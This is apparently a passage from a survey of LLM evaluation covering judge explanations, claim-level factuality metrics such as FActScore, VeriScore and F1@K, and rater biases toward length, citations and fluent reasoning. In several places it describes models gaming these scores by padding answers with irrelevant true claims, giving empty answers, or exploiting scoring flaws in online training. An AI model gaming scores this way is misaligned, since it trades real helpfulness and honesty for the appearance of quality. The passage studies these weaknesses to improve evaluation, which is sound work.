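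One way to test whether an explanation influences the score is to edit the explanation and see whether the score changes. Li and Chaturvedi did this when they deleted stray remarks from a judge's reasons, though they designed the method for a different purpose. The edits changed the scores, so the written reasons had some influence. But most of the unwanted dependence on other criteria remained, which suggests that it came at least partly from the judge's reading of the text rather than from its written reasons.

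Another way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to edit the material being graded. In *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), models graded teaching from classroom transcripts and ranked the sentences by importance. If a ranking is faithful, deleting its top sentences should change the score more than deleting other sentences. The study also compared the rankings with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. It reports that the rankings fit the model's behavior in some cases but not in others.

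A developer can run a small version of this test. Suppose a judge's explanation is that the rich answer about winter lost points for its false claim about the distance to the Sun. The developer can delete that claim and grade the answer again. If the score doesn't rise, the claim was probably not the reason.

### Judges that reason before they reply

Hidden reasoning *r* affects the score whether the judge prints the score or the explanation first, and it also limits what a visible explanation can add. A judge that prints its score first draws it from *p*(*s* | *x*, *r*), while one that explains first draws it from *p*(*s* | *x*, *r*, *e*). Once the judge has settled on a score in its hidden reasoning, the visible explanation *e* can change it little. The effects of writing before scoring, including the narrower spread of scores, then come mainly from the hidden text.

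Feng and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they reply, and removing the visible explanation changed their rate of contradictions by less than three percentage points on either set. For Qwen3-30B, the rate on the hard set rose by almost 24 points. But the rate for Qwen3-4B, which has no hidden reasoning, also changed very little, so other factors can make a judge insensitive to removing the explanation. In a separate test, raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level from low to high made its verdicts slightly more consistent.

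A grader may still reason about its verdict when its hidden reasoning is turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in its visible reply to 99.9% of open-ended questions with thinking mode off. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time across five models, and cut their accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

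These models were answering questions, not grading. A judge may lose less than 15 points by answering directly, because a verdict is a choice among a few options, although checking a long answer for errors is harder than most multiple-choice questions. The result also casts some doubt on experiments with a "no explanation" condition, since some judges may have written explanations anyway if the researchers didn't check the output.

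These judges write the visible explanation after the hidden reasoning that shaped the score. The explanation may leave out a consideration that appears in that reasoning, or add one that played no part in it. Anyone who audits such a judge should read both texts if the developer makes the reasoning available.

### When to require an explanation

An explanation helps most when it contains work someone can check, such as a calculation or a comparison with a source. The prompt should ask for that work explicitly, since GPT-4 still accepted wrong answers when it wrote explanations under the default prompt. If the question has a definite solution, it is safer to have the judge solve it in a separate request, before it sees the answers.

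Explanations also help people find out why a judge disagrees with them. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge and human raters scored interpretations of what people had said. The judge often gave low marks to interpretations that the raters considered accurate because, according to its explanations, they included things "not explicitly stated" in the original. It also gave top marks to some interpretations that stayed close to the original wording and added almost nothing. The scores alone would have shown the disagreement, but the explanations also showed that the judge was reading the criterion narrowly, which an author could correct in the rubric.

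A judge's explanation can persuade an auditor as well as inform them. When people in Zheng and colleagues' study had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The study does not separate those who noticed a real mistake of their own from those who gave way to a confident argument. An auditor should therefore grade the answer before reading the judge's explanation. An explanation written after the judge's score works just as well for auditing, and it cannot distort the score.

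A weak judge that compares two answers probably needs to write an explanation before its verdict. Without one, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B contradicted themselves more often on both of Feng and colleagues' sets. The explanation may help by delaying a verdict that would otherwise depend on which answer came first. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself more often with an explanation, so a developer should try prompts with and without one on a sample of pairs with known winners.

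Another reason to ask a judge for an explanation is that a model can use it to improve its answer. Zhang and colleagues had judges identify up to three weaknesses in an answer and write comments, which the answering model used to revise its answer once. The revised answers scored higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100. When the judges picked the best of several finished answers, they gave only numerical scores, without explanations. The chosen answer beat a single attempt by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with forty. Some of that gain is expected because the judge and the final grader used the same rubric.

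## How factual accuracy is measured in long answers

A judge that gives an answer a single accuracy score has to weigh all its true and false statements at once, often from memory. In claim checking, a program splits the answer into claims, drops any that can't be checked, looks for evidence on each of the rest, and labels each one supported or not supported. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision. Language models usually do the splitting and labeling, so a claim checker is also a model judge, but it answers a much narrower question.

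The rich answer about winter makes about seven claims. Five are true: the Earth's axis is tilted about 23 degrees, each hemisphere leans away from the Sun for part of the year, and during that time sunlight arrives at a low angle, it spreads over more ground, and the days are short. Two are false: that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in the northern winter, and that this adds to the cold. The answer's precision is 5/7, or 0.71. The thin answer and the stray answer contain only true claims, so both score 1.0 and rank above the rich answer, even though it is the only one that explains winter.

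### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied claim checking to short biographies written by language models. They checked whether Wikipedia supports each "atomic fact", a short statement with one piece of information, because they thought truth should depend on a source that readers trust. They considered whole sentences too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

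Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. Min and colleagues then automated the check with a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a model whether each fact is true or false. The best version for each system came within two points of the human score, although it was less reliable on individual facts.

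The annotators could also label a fact irrelevant, which lowered the score as much as an unsupported fact did. They used this label for about 15% of Perplexity's facts, because Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The automated version checks only whether a fact is true, so irrelevant facts can raise its score.

FActScore gives every fact the same weight and assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact. Both assumptions suit dates and job titles better than explanations. FActScore also leaves out cases where the model declines to answer, so a model can keep its score high by declining questions about obscure people. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often the model declines and the average number of facts per answer.

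SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia so it can cover other topics. It adds steps to rewrite vague claims, such as those that begin with "he", and to drop claims irrelevant to the question. Wei and colleagues also added a measure of recall, because precision alone doesn't measure how much an answer contains.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's relevance step also discarded claims worth checking. Their more basic objection was that both earlier methods try to check everything in an answer. SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number", along with opinions and personal anecdotes. It also split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Because these claims overlap, one mistake or success can count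 several times.

VeriScore, an alternative to SAFE, keeps only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. The model that extracts the claims reads each sentence together with its neighbors, so it can replace "he" with a name while extracting claims. Each claim is then used as a search query, and a second model compares it with up to ten search results. Human raters comparing the two methods' lists of claims preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore also found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and almost none in made-up stories, as it should.

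VeriScore is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) bases a faster metric on it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5.

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

Suppose an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them. Then

precision: *P* = *S* ÷ *T*

recall at *K*: *R* = min(1, *S* ÷ *K*)

F1@*K* = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

where *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. If no claim has support, it is 0. The table shows three answers with *K* = 20, the last of them scored in two ways.

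| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 30 claims, 24 supported | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 30 claims, all supported, half of them off the point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same 30 claims, if irrelevant ones don't count as supported | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The five-claim answer has higher precision than the one with 24 supported claims. An extra claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. If all five claims are supported, adding a sixth that is 90% likely to be supported can lower precision but can't raise it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that models trained for precision alone learn to write shorter, less detailed answers.

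F1@*K* has the opposite effect, encouraging guessing until the answer has *K* supported claims. Up to that point, the score is 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The five-claim answer scores 0.40, so adding a claim with a 25% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once recall has reached 1, such a claim can only lower the score.

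The third row shows the effect of padding. Half of the answer's claims are irrelevant, but it gets a perfect score because the formula counts any supported claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model answered that he is an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They point out that a model could even recite the same Wikipedia article for every question and score very well on both precision and detail.

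If irrelevant claims stop counting as supported, the padded answer drops from first place to second, behind the answer with six errors. The size of the drop depends on whether irrelevant claims still count towards the total *T*. In the last row they do, just as errors do. If the checker removed them from the total as well, precision would return to 1.00 and F1@20 would be 0.86, so padding would neither raise nor lower the score.

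#### What recall is measured against

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, separately for each type of question. *K* was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday chatbot requests. Because *K* depends on how much the tested models write, a short answer that fully meets the request loses marks if other models wrote more. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 out of 100, while another averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

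*Only Say What You Know* calls recall at *K* a measure of "helpfulness", which is misleading, since the Leon Wildes answer would have high recall. A better measure compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build such lists automatically. They sample eight answers from a model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. Recall is the share of the list that a new answer covers correctly, so facts about immigration law would not raise the recall of an answer about Leon Wildes. But the list omits any fact that appears in none of the eight answers.

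### Keeping empty answers from winning

Empty answers were a problem before claim checking. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. The benchmark therefore also labels answers as informative if they reduce the uncertainty raised by the question.

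The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. Nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were therefore uninformative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. Changing GPT-3's prompt greatly affected how often its answers were truthful but hardly changed how often they were both truthful and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful seem to have done so mostly by making it give less information.

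FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, deals with the same problem in long answers. Each of its 1,719 tasks gives the model a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The benchmark therefore tests faithfulness, and a model that corrected the misprinted date in the Eiffel Tower leaflet would fail. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how model judges check the answers. An answer fails if any claim that needs support from the document lacks it. The answer must also address the request well enough to count as eligible.

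Answers that fail the eligibility check count as inaccurate. Without this check, a model could pass by writing almost nothing. For example, a model asked to summarize the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report could answer, "Wind energy is good because it's renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too." This answer is faithful to the report but omits all the report's information on costs, location and wildlife.

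In the first version of the benchmark, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges said it was. This rule catches the worst answers but lets through those with little detail. It lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and the top two changed places. The judges were also not very good at identifying ineligible answers. With its best prompt, each had a macro F1 of 0.55 to 0.61 against human labels.

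Among answers that meet the eligibility check's minimum, the benchmark still favors shorter ones. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then passes about 90% of the time, and one with thirty passes about 55% of the time. Average precision would be 0.98 for both, so the all-or-nothing rule penalizes length more than a precision score would.

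*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2 in December 2025, with the same tasks but a revised prompt and two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all between 69% and 70%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored below their predecessors.

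The four leaders come from the same two companies as the judges. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rate their own answers about three points higher than those of other models. This bias may have helped the leaders slightly, but it can't explain most of the differences, because GPT-5.1 and o3 also come from one of these companies. The judges' macro F1 against human labels was about 0.65, which is another reason to give small gaps little weight.

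The same leaderboard measures content directly in a test of questions about images, for which people listed the essential facts a good answer needs. An answer passes only if it covers most of these facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 3 Pro (64.7% against 57.3%), but Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often (68.4% against 59.9%). Their overall scores were nearly the same, at 44.1% for GPT-5 and 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a single accuracy figure would have hidden that GPT-5 was more prone to omissions and Gemini 3 Pro to false statements.

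### How much the scores depend on the method

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (October 2026) audited VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They ran it on long answers by Llama 3.1 8B and by five versions of that model trained to be more factual. The answers were about 490 biographies and 250 replies to other factual questions. The trained versions hardly improved on the original. They then kept the answers fixed and changed one part of the measurement at a time.

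#### Relevance

In one test, a model labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and irrelevant claims no longer counted as supported. For the models that wrote long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other questions. About two fifths of their biographies contained at least one supported claim that did not address the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. VeriScore counted these claims as supported. It also counted twice nearly identical claims that a woman was a community leader.

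The effect of filler is probably smaller than the drop suggests, because the filter also removed many claims that belonged in the answer. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

#### Evidence

Changing the evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, including a drop from 0.35 to 0.14 for the original Llama. The ranking of the models also changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly every claim supported by Wikipedia was also supported by web search. An answer with 60% precision against Wikipedia is therefore quite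 different in quality from one with 60% precision against web search.

#### Scoring rules

F1@*K* also depends on the choice of *K*. For the same biographies, the original model scored 0.44 with *K* = 5, the median for a group of twelve models, and 0.33 with *K* = 29, the median for a single model scored alone. Claim extraction is noisy as well. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

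Precision also depends on how answers without claims are scored. One of the trained models answered most questions in a word or two, usually without making a claim. Its precision on the general questions was 0.10 if answers without claims scored zero and 0.78 if they were left out. Reporting only the second number would make this model look the most accurate, although it was the least informative.

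#### Rejected claims

The two researchers also checked VeriScore's verdicts on whether 300 sampled claims were supported. They saw the search results but not the verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, their judgments matched 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The precision VeriScore reports is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The gap could be large. Suppose VeriScore accepts 12 of the 28 claims in a biography (43% precision), which is close to the original model's average. If the audit's percentages applied to all claims, about 17 of the 28 (61%) would have support. This estimate is rough because the sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims they both judged.

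Even the corrected figure leaves out some true claims. The researchers could use only the search results and counted a claim as unsupported if the results did not settle it, so they would have upheld the rejection of a true claim if the search found nothing about it. In Song and colleagues' study, people checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, 42% undecided and only 3% contradicted. VeriScore counts the last two groups together as unsupported, so the evidence does not contradict about 94% of the claims it should label unsupported. Some of these are surely false, but the score can't show how many.

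Checking facts against Wikipedia penalizes uncommon detail. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from Perplexity that annotators had rejected. In seven cases, the annotators rejected the fact only after reading the whole Wikipedia page, often because the page did not mention it. One such fact was that the subject of a biography had given money to charity. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Most of that drop is probably due to real errors, but shorter Wikipedia pages would also lower precision.

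Claim checking also penalizes explanation. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but few web pages state outright that one led to the other. Claims from answers to "explain it simply" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies, and longer claims are harder to confirm. An in-depth answer makes many claims about causes and connections, so it may score lower on precision even when all of them are true.

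A third label would make the scores easier to interpret. Li, Wang and colleagues sort claims into supported, refuted and undecided, and train their truthfulness model only on the first two groups. If developers reported the percentage of claims in each group, they could distinguish a model that makes false claims from one that makes claims the search could not settle.

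## How readers and model judges rate well-grounded answers

Claim checking can show that one answer is better supported than another, but developers often choose between models using ratings from people or model judges. If those raters prefer poorly grounded answers, improving a model's grounding will lower its ratings.

Raters could score well-grounded answers lower for three reasons. The answers may contain less of what readers want, raters may overlook the errors in poorly grounded answers, or raters may reward length, fluency and a confident tone regardless of content. Lower scores reflect a real loss to readers only in the first case, because in the other two the raters have misjudged the answers.

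### Answers that copy their sources

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found a strong negative relationship between grounding and perceived helpfulness. The study put 1,450 questions to four generative search engines, which search the web and write an answer with citations. Annotators first rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, then checked its citations against the cited pages.

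| System, early 2023 | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support | Perceived helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

The correlation between citation accuracy, in the first column of figures, and perceived helpfulness is −0.96, but it is calculated from only four systems' averages, and the helpfulness ratings span only 0.28 points. The correlation weakens to about −0.53 when grounding is measured by the share of fully supported sentences, and it is negative only because of YouChat, which cited very little. Among the other three systems, helpfulness rises with the share of supported sentences.

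Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Systems that stayed closer to the wording of the cited pages had more accurate citations, since copied text nearly always agrees with its source. But copied text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use, so a low rating was fair.

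In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) separated copying from grounding by using the same source passages for several types of answer. GPT-4 first wrote an answer made up mostly of quotations, then revised it in three ways.

| Type of answer | What it may do with the quotations | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Link them with a few words | 57 |
| Paraphrased | Reword them, keeping all the information | 60 |
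| Entailed | Drop information and draw conclusions, but add no new claims | 33 |
| Abstractive | Add claims without a citation | 38 |

Annotators rated the perceived helpfulness of answers to 480 questions on a scale from 1 to 3. Quoted answers got the lowest ratings of the four types, and entailed answers did much better. When a quoted answer got less than the top rating, its entailed version got the top rating in 89.6% of cases. Some of that improvement would occur with any second rating, because some low ratings are due to chance.

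One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer was four sentences of facts about the films and directors, with no yes or no. The entailed answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. Both answers were grounded, but the shorter one was more useful because it included the conclusion.

These results suggest that copying from sources makes an answer seem less helpful, but staying grounded in them doesn't have to. An entailed answer adds no information beyond its sources, and at least 95% of the citations in these answers were accurate. The entailed answers were also the shortest, so extra length can't explain their higher ratings. But the annotators were told to value concise answers, and many other raters may not.

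Worledge and colleagues also tested the 2024 version of Google's Gemini chatbot. Annotators rated its answers about as helpful as the entailed ones, although citations fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences, compared with more than 75% of those in the entailed answers. The annotators rated helpfulness with the citation markers removed, so they had little opportunity to reward better support.

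Support for a claim matters more when a reader wants to check it. Checking a sentence took over 40% longer in a paraphrased answer than in a quoted one. It took about three times as long when GPT-4 answered from memory and a separate program added the citations afterwards.

### Errors that readers overlook

The best evidence that readers overlook errors comes from an experiment on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Models wrote product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

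The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed the most in assertive answers. A cautious tone made answers seem less accurate to the crowdworkers, who reported more errors in them than in answers with an ordinary tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers used their own labels as the standard, and they knew what they expected to find. The models are also old. But the experiment varied the tone directly, so it is better evidence of a bias than a correlation across existing answers would be. If the bias persists, a model that admits uncertainty when its sources provide little evidence may get lower ratings for accuracy.

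Factual errors also had little influence on overall ratings. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues had one group check 900 answers for ten kinds of error and another rate the quality of the same answers by their own standards. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered them much less. Some raters may have cared less about errors, but the tone experiment suggests that many did not notice them.

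### More citations or better ones

Citations could help readers notice unsupported claims, but only if readers check the cited pages. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and chose the better answer. For about 800 of these conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The researchers then estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning.

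Users favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more citations that supported their claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Either coefficient means that if two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, an answer one unit higher in such citations on the study's normalized scale has about a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

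Length may explain some of this correlation. Users also preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. The length coefficient was lower for simple factual questions, at 0.156.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat setting, where they turned off inline citations. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and rated the two as tied 245 times. On factual questions, however, they significantly preferred the version with search. Users may therefore value the information that search adds even when they can't see citations, although search does not guarantee that every claim has support.

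#### Researchers as readers

Researchers seem to judge citations differently from the general public. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers, who could open the sources, judged answers to scientific questions. It estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others, including length and content, constant. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer that spread its citations over more sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

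A smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators showed the same pattern. Answers lost 6.5 points for having more citations and gained 11.7 for having more varied ones. They lost 10.1 points when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, a mismatch that readers can notice without opening a source.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for literature reviews, where answers with more citations consistently got higher preference scores. The two results may be compatible, because a review with more citations usually draws on more sources, and Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of citation number and source variety separately. Their analysis does not measure whether the citations support the claims, so it covers only signs of grounding.

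Systems that write long research reports show a similar gap between quantity and accuracy. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored highest for comprehensiveness and averaged about 111 "effective citations" per report, far more than any other system, but Perplexity's research system cited its sources more accurately. Among ordinary models with search tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score and strong citation accuracy, so a model can cite accurately and still score well overall.

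### Google's AI Overviews

Rewarding grounding would still help raters choose better answers if well-grounded answers were usually more accurate. *Does the Citation Matter?* tested whether they are, using Google's AI Overviews from September 2026. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews on the physicians' HealthBench rubrics, and a classifier checked each overview's statements against the cited pages.

The share of supported statements in an overview was almost unrelated to its accuracy score (rank correlation 0.01) or to its combined score for accuracy and completeness (also 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points on the combined score, and those with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

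The grounding itself was poor. Cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements the classifier could check, after a correction for its mistakes. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

Measurement error probably makes the relationship between grounding and the combined score look weaker than it is. The classifier could check only about 3.5 statements per overview and agreed with people on 81% of a test sample, and GPT-4.1 also makes grading mistakes. For questions of up to 44 words, the measured correlation was 0.06, which is statistically significant but very weak. Even if measurement error had halved it, the true correlation would be only 0.12.

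One possible reason is that Gemini writes much of the overview from what it learned in training and finds citations afterwards. The answer can then be right even when the cited page contains nothing about it. Also, 89% of the lost accuracy points were due to missing content rather than false content, and better citations for the existing statements would not recover those points.

The study also offers a test of whether better-grounded answers are less complete. The correlation between grounding and completeness was −0.04 and not quite significant, so there is little sign of such a trade-off in these overviews. The study did not ask users how helpful they found the answers, so it can't show whether they would have preferred the better-grounded overviews.

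### Length and length-controlled win rates

Model judges can reward length even when the extra text adds nothing. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding new information, and added the reworded items to the original lists. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the longer answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

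Some newer judges still favor longer answers. On the smaller set of scientific questions, a length advantage of one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B, 11.2 with Gemma 3 27B and 5.9 with Qwen3-30B. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge answers, showed no significant length preference. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias to the prompt, each judge gave the same verdict as before at least 97% of the time.

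A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. On the same questions, length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with human annotators, more than with any of the model judges. On the larger set, length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices. A word count doesn't show whether an extra paragraph explains something or only repeats it.

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as those of the reference model. AlpacaEval, another benchmark with a fixed reference model, introduced one in 2024. In a simplified version,

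log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *d*

where *p* is the model's chance of winning, *d* is the difference in length, *b* is the effect of length on the judge, and *a* is the model's advantage at equal length. Setting *d* to 0 gives

length-controlled win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons and its answers are always one unit longer than the reference answers. If *b* is 0.334, the length coefficient for Search Arena users, then *a* is 0.405 − 0.334 = 0.071. The length-controlled win rate is about 52%, so most of the model's lead disappears.

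Controlling for length would also discount useful content that makes an answer longer, such as the rich answer's explanation of winter, along with any padding. Suppose a developer trains a model to leave out unsupported claims, and its ordinary win rate falls while its length-controlled win rate stays the same. The judge may have been rewarding padding before, or the new answers may have lost useful content. The developer could find out which by checking the answers against a list of facts they should contain.

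### What judges make of references and reasoning

A judge without access to the sources can assess only how the citations look. Hou and colleagues tested this by altering the reference list of one answer in each pair but not its text. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or shuffling the words in the titles, lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, although a reader who followed the links would reach the wrong pages.

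The judges also reacted more strongly to wrong past years than to future years, which are obviously impossible. They were therefore sensitive to the reference list but did not reliably assess whether it was valid. Such judges could rate a well-grounded answer with a few typing errors below a poorly grounded one with a tidy list.

Fluent reasoning can mislead judges in a similar way. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess very short answers to 500 factual questions people had typed into Google. In one condition the judges saw only the answer, and in the other they also saw the reasoning the answering model had written before it. The table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of wrong answers that four of the judges each accepted as correct.

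| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, no reasoning shown | Qwen3-8B's, reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's, no reasoning shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small model, misled the small judge but helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude reject wrong answers. Claude also became stricter overall, rejecting 44% of right answers, up from 9%. Reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 misled all four judges. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong.

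They then tested whether the flow of the reasoning affects whether judges accept an answer. They added four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for all answers, right and wrong, fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. It fell only to 39.2% when the statements came at the end. How smoothly the reasoning began therefore influenced the judges, though it has no bearing on whether the final answer is true.

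Judges may also miss errors that require expertise to notice. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), dietitians and clinical psychologists compared answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with model judges on the better answer 68% of the time, and the psychologists 64%. These figures don't show how many of the disagreements concerned facts.

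A developer can hide the reasoning behind a short answer from the judge, but in a long answer the explanation is part of what the judge has to grade. The developer can instead give the judge the cited passages to compare with the claims, so the judge has less need to rely on how convincing the claims sound.

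## What happens when models are trained to be more factual

To test whether better grounding makes answers less helpful, researchers train a model to make fewer unsupported claims and have a judge compare its answers with those of the same model before that training. This is a cleaner test than comparing existing systems, which differ in too many other ways to settle the question. If better grounding does make answers less helpful, the trained model's win rate should drop below 50% as its factual precision rises.

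Even then, the cause of the drop would be unclear. The new answers might leave out content that the old ones had, or they might contain true statements that don't address the question. Researchers also need to count the supported claims in each answer to tell which.

Most of these experiments combine two or three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it sees a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to make the better one more likely, usually with an algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO). In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a program scores them, and the model learns to write more answers like those that scored well. Online training is more likely to teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, because the model can discover a high-scoring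 trick that wasn't in the training data and then use it more and more.

### FLAME

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first measured what ordinary training does to factuality. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers, then used preference training to make it follow instructions better. The preference-trained model did follow instructions better, winning 72.9% of comparisons with the fine-tuned one. But its biographies averaged 24.6 correct and 35.0 incorrect facts, up from 21.1 correct and 26.8 incorrect. About 70% of the net increase in facts was incorrect.

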